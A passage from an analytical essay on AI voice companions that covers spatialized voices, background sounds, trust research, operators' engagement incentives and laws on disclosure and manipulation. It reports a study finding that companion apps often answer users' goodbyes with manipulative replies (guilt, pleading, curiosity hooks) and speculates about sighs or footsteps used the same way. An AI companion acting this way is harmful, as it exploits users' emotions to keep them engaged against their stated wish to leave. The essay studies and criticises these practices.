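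Some human qualities also matter more for trust than others. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found, across more than 2,000 interactions, that people trusted a language model more when it seemed warm, competent and able to understand their feelings. Seeming to share those feelings mainly predicted how close people felt to it. Footsteps don't directly suggest any of these qualities, so they could make an agent seem more human without making it seem more reliable.

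### Unease at an almost human voice

A voice that sounds nearly human might put people off instead of winning their trust. In 1970, Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as the robots become more human-like, until they are almost human and seem eerie. He called this dip in affection the uncanny valley. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that measured both this effect and trust. Many found that eeriness reduced trust, but others found no effect. Most of the 53 used still images or imagined situations and relied on what people said about their trust.

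The evidence for an uncanny valley in voices is weak. Alipour and colleagues cite research in which the most human-sounding speech did not consistently seem eerie. In the travel-assistant study, people liked an AI-generated voice about as much as the recorded human one. A human recording distorted to sound robotic did repel some listeners, and 32 of 195 viewers described it as unclear, weird or unpleasant. But listeners had rated it the least lifelike of the four voices, so poor sound quality explains the reaction better than closeness to a human voice does. Even that voice did not significantly reduce viewers' trust in Otto's competence, benevolence and integrity.

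A companion whose voice seems to come from a particular spot in the room could still be unsettling, because the user hears someone there but can't see anyone. Any such unease might make new users more cautious and then wear off as they got used to the sound, but no one has tested this.

### When the agent sounds distracted

Cheng and colleagues suggest that signs of inattention might help users detach from an agent and use their own judgement. Ideally, the agent would then seem less reliable but no less well-meaning. Similarly, someone who asks a friend about train times while the friend is cooking would check the timetable without thinking less of the friend.

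Their results only partly support this idea. Foley made participants feel less understood by the agent, which could reduce trust in its competence. But it also made the agent less likeable, which may have more to do with trust in its motives. The ratings cannot show whether one kind of trust fell without the other.

A listener who trusts the agent's competence less would not necessarily make better decisions. In the invented example, suppose the sound of typing led the listener to accept 68 right answers and 10 wrong ones from the present-seeming voice, instead of 78 and 14. Overreliance would fall from 70% to 50%, but correct decisions would also fall, from 84 to 78. Foley also reduced participants' own attention, so a listener might doubt the agent more and still catch fewer of its mistakes.

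Continued trust in the agent's motives could also be a disadvantage. A user who thinks of a companion as a distracted friend may excuse a misleading recommendation as an honest mistake, even if it reflects what the operator wants to sell.

### What this implies for a located voice

Nobody seems to have tested whether giving a voice a location makes people accept more wrong answers, and the related studies do not establish which way the effect would go. Warmth made people agree more, but in the 2026 experiment spatialization did not detectably make the agent more likeable. It did make the agent seem nearer, but the only evidence here linking presence to belief is a correlation. Zhou and colleagues also found in a meta-analysis that people already rely on agents about as much as on equally capable humans, so making an agent seem more like a person in the room may change little.

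If a located voice affects error detection, it may do so mainly by changing how easy the words are to hear. In a noisy room, a voice that is easier to follow could help a user notice a contradiction. In a quiet room it would help little, and Foley played over the agent's speech could hide an incorrect word.

Presence might matter more for trust in the agent's motives, though this is conjecture. A voice that keeps someone company at home every evening may come to seem like a friend's, and people don't usually expect a friend to be working for someone else. Closeness could also make unwelcome advice harder to take, as the experiment with the disagreeing robot suggested. To measure trust in motives, researchers could have the agent recommend its operator's product when a better one is available, and count how often people accept the recommendation from each voice.

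## Operators' incentives and possible safeguards

The sixth premise is that companies running AI companions have reason to exploit the effects of presence on their users. If an operator earns more when people keep using its product, and it tests different versions and keeps the one that best retains users, it could end up with a manipulative sound even if no designer intended to manipulate anyone.

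### From revenue to sound

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) argues that advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases all reward operators for keeping users engaged. Of the six popular companion apps it examined, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and all except Flourish sold premium extras.

Advertising brings in more money with every extra minute of use. A flat subscription brings in the same amount however long the subscriber talks, and each minute costs the operator money. At the $0.05 a minute that OpenAI charges developers for its voice model, a subscriber paying, say, $15 a month would use up the fee in 300 minutes, or about ten minutes a day. An operator running its own model might pay less, but it would still want people to renew more than it wanted them to talk for hours.

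An operator that charges a flat rate would benefit from offering company without conversation. Recordings of someone turning pages cost almost nothing to play, and if they made a silent evening feel less lonely, users might think the subscription worth keeping. This is conjecture, but it suggests that flat-rate pricing would change which sounds an operator prefers without removing the incentive to use them.

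Operators can test variations on their users, and large operators can measure the effects very precisely. Chai and Replika have millions of active users, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Suppose half of an app's new users are still using it after a month, and the operator wants to know whether a located voice would raise that to 51%. The operator would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few university laboratories could recruit that many, but a large app could enrol its ordinary new users. Operators could therefore find effects on use that are too small for outside researchers to detect, without measuring attachment or trust. There is no public evidence that any operator has run such a test on located sound.

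Finally, companies that test features keep whatever raises use. In the 2026 experiment, participants ranked the versions with Foley lower, while spatialization did not detectably affect their preferences. A company that tested for preference would probably drop the Foley and might keep the spatialized voice, as the incentive argument predicts. But companies often measure time spent or renewals instead, and people sometimes stay longer in conversations they do not enjoy.

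### What companion apps did when users said goodbye

The best evidence of this comes from the same study of companion apps, in which De Freitas and colleagues had a language model play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. The share that did was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none.

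The 37% rate is for the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The paper's abstract instead describes it as 37% of 1,200 "real farewells". The companions' replies were real, but no human user wrote the goodbyes.

Incentives do not fully explain the differences between apps. Chai carried advertisements, as PolyBuzz and Talkie did, yet its rate was less than a quarter of theirs. Several apps also offer many characters, and some popular characters may be possessive because users like that kind of drama. De Freitas and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions, optimisation or side effects of training, and whether designers know how common it is.

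To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies (the neutral one differed slightly) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

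| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Extra time | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hinting at something still to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complaining that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

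Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did. The hint added about three messages and 80 seconds. It produced almost 16 times as many messages as the neutral farewell, but the ratio is that large partly because hardly anyone answered the neutral one. The researchers found no sign that people stayed because they enjoyed it. Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint, and anger contributed to the number of messages people sent after each of the five replies.

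Politeness also seems to have mattered. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had replied at least once more. In 75% of these, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered courteously. One reassured the companion that it had been "more than enough". The participants all knew they were talking to an AI, so this supports the first premise, at least for text.

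The experiment was somewhat artificial because participants were paid and said goodbye when told to. But the effect did not depend on a long acquaintance: in a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. An operator could therefore profit from this kind of cue even if the fourth premise were false and presence did not increase attachment.

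These results also show that an operator's choice of tactics depends on what it measures. An operator that measured session length would keep all five. One that measured renewals might drop the pleading and the grabbing, which made people much more inclined to quit, but it would have no reason to drop the hint.

In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. The published ratings are less clear-cut. Readers judged the hint significantly more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but were no more inclined to quit or to warn others about the app. They may have noticed the manipulation without minding it very much. A newer summary in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive manipulative intent, so noticing seems to offer some protection.

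The study covered written replies, so it is not evidence that any operator uses spatial or incidental sound in this way. But instead of writing that it grabs the user's arm, a voice companion could play footsteps moving towards the door, or sigh. Neither sound would appear in a transcript, so an auditor would have to record the audio, including where each sound seemed to come from.

Sound could also weaken reputational pressure on operators, because a screenshot can't capture a sigh. After the experiment with 1,161 people, one participant posted a screenshot of the companion's reply on Reddit, where others called it "clingy" and "possessive". Legal risk might restrain operators more, but only if the law covers cues such as sighs.

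### When a cue is manipulative

De Freitas and colleagues call a reply manipulative when it appeals to a particular emotion, comes after the user has clearly signalled that they intend to leave, and tries to override that intention by exploiting emotional vulnerability. This definition works for goodbyes but is too narrow to cover a companion that plays on a user's feelings while recommending a paid upgrade. In Karpas's programme, Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes "dark patterns" much more broadly, as interactions that nudge users in a direction that puts the company's interests first. Her description would also cover ordinary advertisements.

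A sound can influence emotions without being manipulative. Film music changes how the audience feels, often without their noticing, and the footsteps may be made in a studio with a tray of gravel. But people go to the cinema partly for these effects, and the soundtrack does not stop them from leaving.

A typing sound played during a delay falsely suggests that the agent is using a keyboard, but it also correctly signals that the system is working on an answer, which is more useful to the user. Most users would presumably behave the same way if they knew how the sound was made. The practice would be harder to defend if the operator lengthened the delay, or played the sound while the system was doing nothing, to make the answer seem more carefully considered.

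A sigh that plays when the user tries to leave is much harder to justify. It implies that the agent is hurt, it comes just after the user has decided to go, and the operator benefits if the user stays. A user who turned on "realistic sounds" in a menu would not be agreeing to this.

It should not matter very much whether anyone intended the sigh to have this effect. Suppose software automatically tests twenty sounds, finds that users who hear a sigh stay 40 seconds longer, and starts playing it to everyone. The user is in the same position as if a designer had planned it. Intention does affect how much blame the operator deserves, and an operator that sees the result and keeps the sigh is then using it deliberately.

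A voice that always comes from the same chair is harder to judge, but it does not seem manipulative in itself, because it is not timed to influence a decision and the user may have asked for it. It would become manipulative if it moved closer whenever the user mentioned cancelling.

Researchers could decide doubtful cases by telling users exactly what a sound does and when it plays, then seeing whether they keep it. Few film-goers would ask for the music to be removed, but many users would probably turn off the sigh. But someone already very attached to a companion might keep any sound, so researchers should also check whether the sound makes people stay longer without enjoying the conversation more, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

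### Telling users that it is a machine

Lawmakers have used disclosure more than any other safeguard. A label can stay on screen throughout a conversation, but a voice-only companion has to interrupt itself to give notice. Users soon forget a brief notice and find frequent ones annoying.

Luria objects that disclosure addresses a mistake few people make. In her team's research, nearly all users knew they were talking to an AI, and knowing it did not change how they responded. The polite goodbyes fit this objection. But in the month-long trial of warm chatbots, users became somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, so users may have a false belief to correct after weeks of use, even if they had none at the start.

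How a companion delivers the notice that it is an AI could matter as much as when. If the usual voice says from its usual place in the room that it is only an AI, the user may take this as modesty or even a bid for sympathy. A different voice with no location would break the illusion more clearly. The notice would be badly timed if it interrupted a user talking about a bereavement, and straight after a goodbye it could further delay the user. Nobody seems to have compared these options.

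A marker in the voice itself would avoid interruptions. In a 2025 article for IEEE Spectrum, the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier proposed that AI voices should pass through a ring modulator, the device that gave many robots in old films and television programmes their voices. It multiplies the voice by a low, steady tone. For a component of the voice at frequency f and a tone at frequency m, the result is:

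cos(2πft) × cos(2πmt) = ½ cos(2π(f − m)t) + ½ cos(2π(f + m)t)

Each frequency therefore splits into two. A voice with a pitch of 120 Hz has overtones at 240 Hz, 360 Hz and so on. With a 50 Hz tone, these three frequencies become 70, 170, 190, 290, 310 and 410 Hz. They are no longer multiples of 120 Hz, so the voice sounds metallic. The effect is easy to produce, and a listener can recognise it within a word or two.

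An audible marker such as a metallic voice would not remove the sense of a shared room, because the voice can still seem to come from a chair. Its effect on trust is uncertain. The distorted voice in the travel-assistant study did not significantly reduce trust, and in one of Scott-Sharoni's experiments, people followed a robotic agent's advice more. A marker might therefore reduce trust in a companion's motives while increasing trust in its answers.

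### Inattention as a seam

Cheng and colleagues suggest that signs of inattention could gently remind users that they are dealing with a machine. A deliberately noticeable feature that serves this purpose is called a seam.

The findings of Cheng and colleagues give a reason to doubt that these sound cues can be relied on to remind users that the agent isn't human. Participants who found the agent rude were judging it as a person, and the researchers say that the cues encouraged people to anthropomorphise it.

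The friend in Borges and Gill's account reacted in much the same way when the agent Liv didn't respond to her baby's photo. She was hurt and took the silence as a slight, though silence from software is unremarkable.

An agent's seeming inattention could still help users detach, much as a bored dinner companion makes it easier to go home. It could also hurt lonely users, and it might make anxious users try harder to win the agent's attention.

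A better way to break the illusion that a person is present would be to change the voice in a way no person could. The voice could seem to move from the chair to inside the user's head for one sentence, or lose its room echo whenever it gave medical or financial advice. To compare the two approaches, researchers could give some users a companion that sounds distracted, others one whose voice briefly loses its location, and the rest neither. They could then count how many wrong answers each group accepts and ask how hurt or ignored the users felt.

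Operators have little reason to adopt either kind of safeguard voluntarily. If they test sounds and keep only what users like, they would probably remove deliberate breaks in the illusion along with unpopular sounds such as stapling.

### Controls, exits and tests before release

Giving users control over the sounds makes sense because people disagreed so much about them. Separate switches for the voice's location and for Foley would let someone keep the voice in its place in the room but turn off the typing sounds. The default settings matter because many people never change them. Switches would help least with users who are becoming dependent, since they may be the least likely to want the companion to feel more distant.

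Ending a conversation is a particular problem without a screen. In the goodbye experiment, participants had a prominent button for ending the conversation, and many still replied. Someone wearing earphones may have to say that they are leaving, which gives the system a chance each time to keep them talking. De Freitas and colleagues analysed three sets of written conversations and found a goodbye in 12% to 23% of them, rising to more than half among some of the longest. Spoken goodbyes may well be more common. A simple remedy would be a stop command that silences the voice and all other sounds at once, with no reply from the agent.

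Before release, operators could also give a located voice to a random half of their test users and measure dependence and overreliance as well as time spent and subscription renewals. A trial of a few hundred people could reveal a large problem but could not rule out a small one. To look for smaller problems, operators would need to keep measuring after release, when they have enough users to detect a one-percentage-point change in renewals. They could detect a similar change in harm if they also surveyed users about it with suitable questions.

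### What the law requires of a voice without a screen

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It has no general exemption for voice systems, but it does exempt a stand-alone speaker that acts as a voice assistant, provided the device does not sustain a relationship and is unlikely to produce emotional responses. A companion running on a smart speaker would therefore probably fall under the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that whether repeated contact counts as "sustained" may be open to interpretation.

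California's companion chatbot law requires operators to tell users that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human. Someone who has installed a companion app presumably knows it is artificial, even if it plays realistic footsteps. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and suggests that cautious companies give the notice anyway. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose the AI regardless of that test and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours.

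The law also requires operators to warn users that companions may not suit some minors. They must give this warning in the app, the browser or "any other format" people use for access, which for glasses or earphones could mean saying it aloud. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Earlier drafts of the bill came much closer to addressing manipulative sound. One version analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging increased use. In July 2025 the bill still targeted "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users emotionally, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025). Such a rule could have covered a companion that sighs when the user leaves. The enacted text contains neither provision.

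California added protections for minors on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the new law limits the time minors can spend with chatbots, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law also amends the section of the 2025 law that contains the disclosure rules (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Under the state's usual timetable, it takes effect in January 2027 at the earliest. Time limits would reduce a teenager's exposure to every cue, whether or not anyone had shown it to be harmful. For an audio companion, though, someone will have to decide whether time counts as use when the only sound is background noise, such as pages turning.

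OpenAI supported the new law, even though the law restricts use by teenagers. This is some evidence that reputation and legal risk can outweigh the value of extra usage, but OpenAI depends less on companionship than a companion app does.

New York's law suits audio better because it explicitly allows spoken notices. *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators to state "either verbally or in writing" that the user is not communicating with a human. They must do this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues. An adult who talked to a companion from seven until eleven in the evening would hear the notice at seven and again by ten, while the same adult in California might not hear one at all.

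The New York law does not define when one interaction ends and the next begins, as Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes. An evening with a companion that stays audible but speaks only occasionally could therefore count as one long interaction or a dozen short ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

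In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure that people are clearly told they are dealing with an AI system, no later than the first interaction, unless this is obvious from the context. A spoken notice at the start could be enough, since the article does not require reminders. Article 5 bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest that manipulative goodbyes match this description. But the ban applies only when a technique materially impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An extra 80 seconds of conversation is very unlikely to meet this test, though a spatially located voice that led a vulnerable user into months of dependence might, if the connection could be proved.

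In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services. Providers of emotional companionship would have to offer an easy way out, not obstruct users who want to leave, and stop promptly when asked. They would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. For an audio product, the provision on leaving would amount to requiring the stop command described above, and it would rule out responding to a user's attempt to leave with a sigh or a blocked door.

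The US Federal Trade Commission has general authority to act against unfair or deceptive practices. Its staff have described dark patterns as designs that obscure, subvert or impair consumers' autonomy, which could include sounds as well as buttons. In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.ai, to explain how they make money from engagement with companions and how they test for harm. The orders did not require any company to change its product. Answers to the same questions would show whether an operator had tested spatially located voices or incidental sounds, and which results it had used to decide what to keep.
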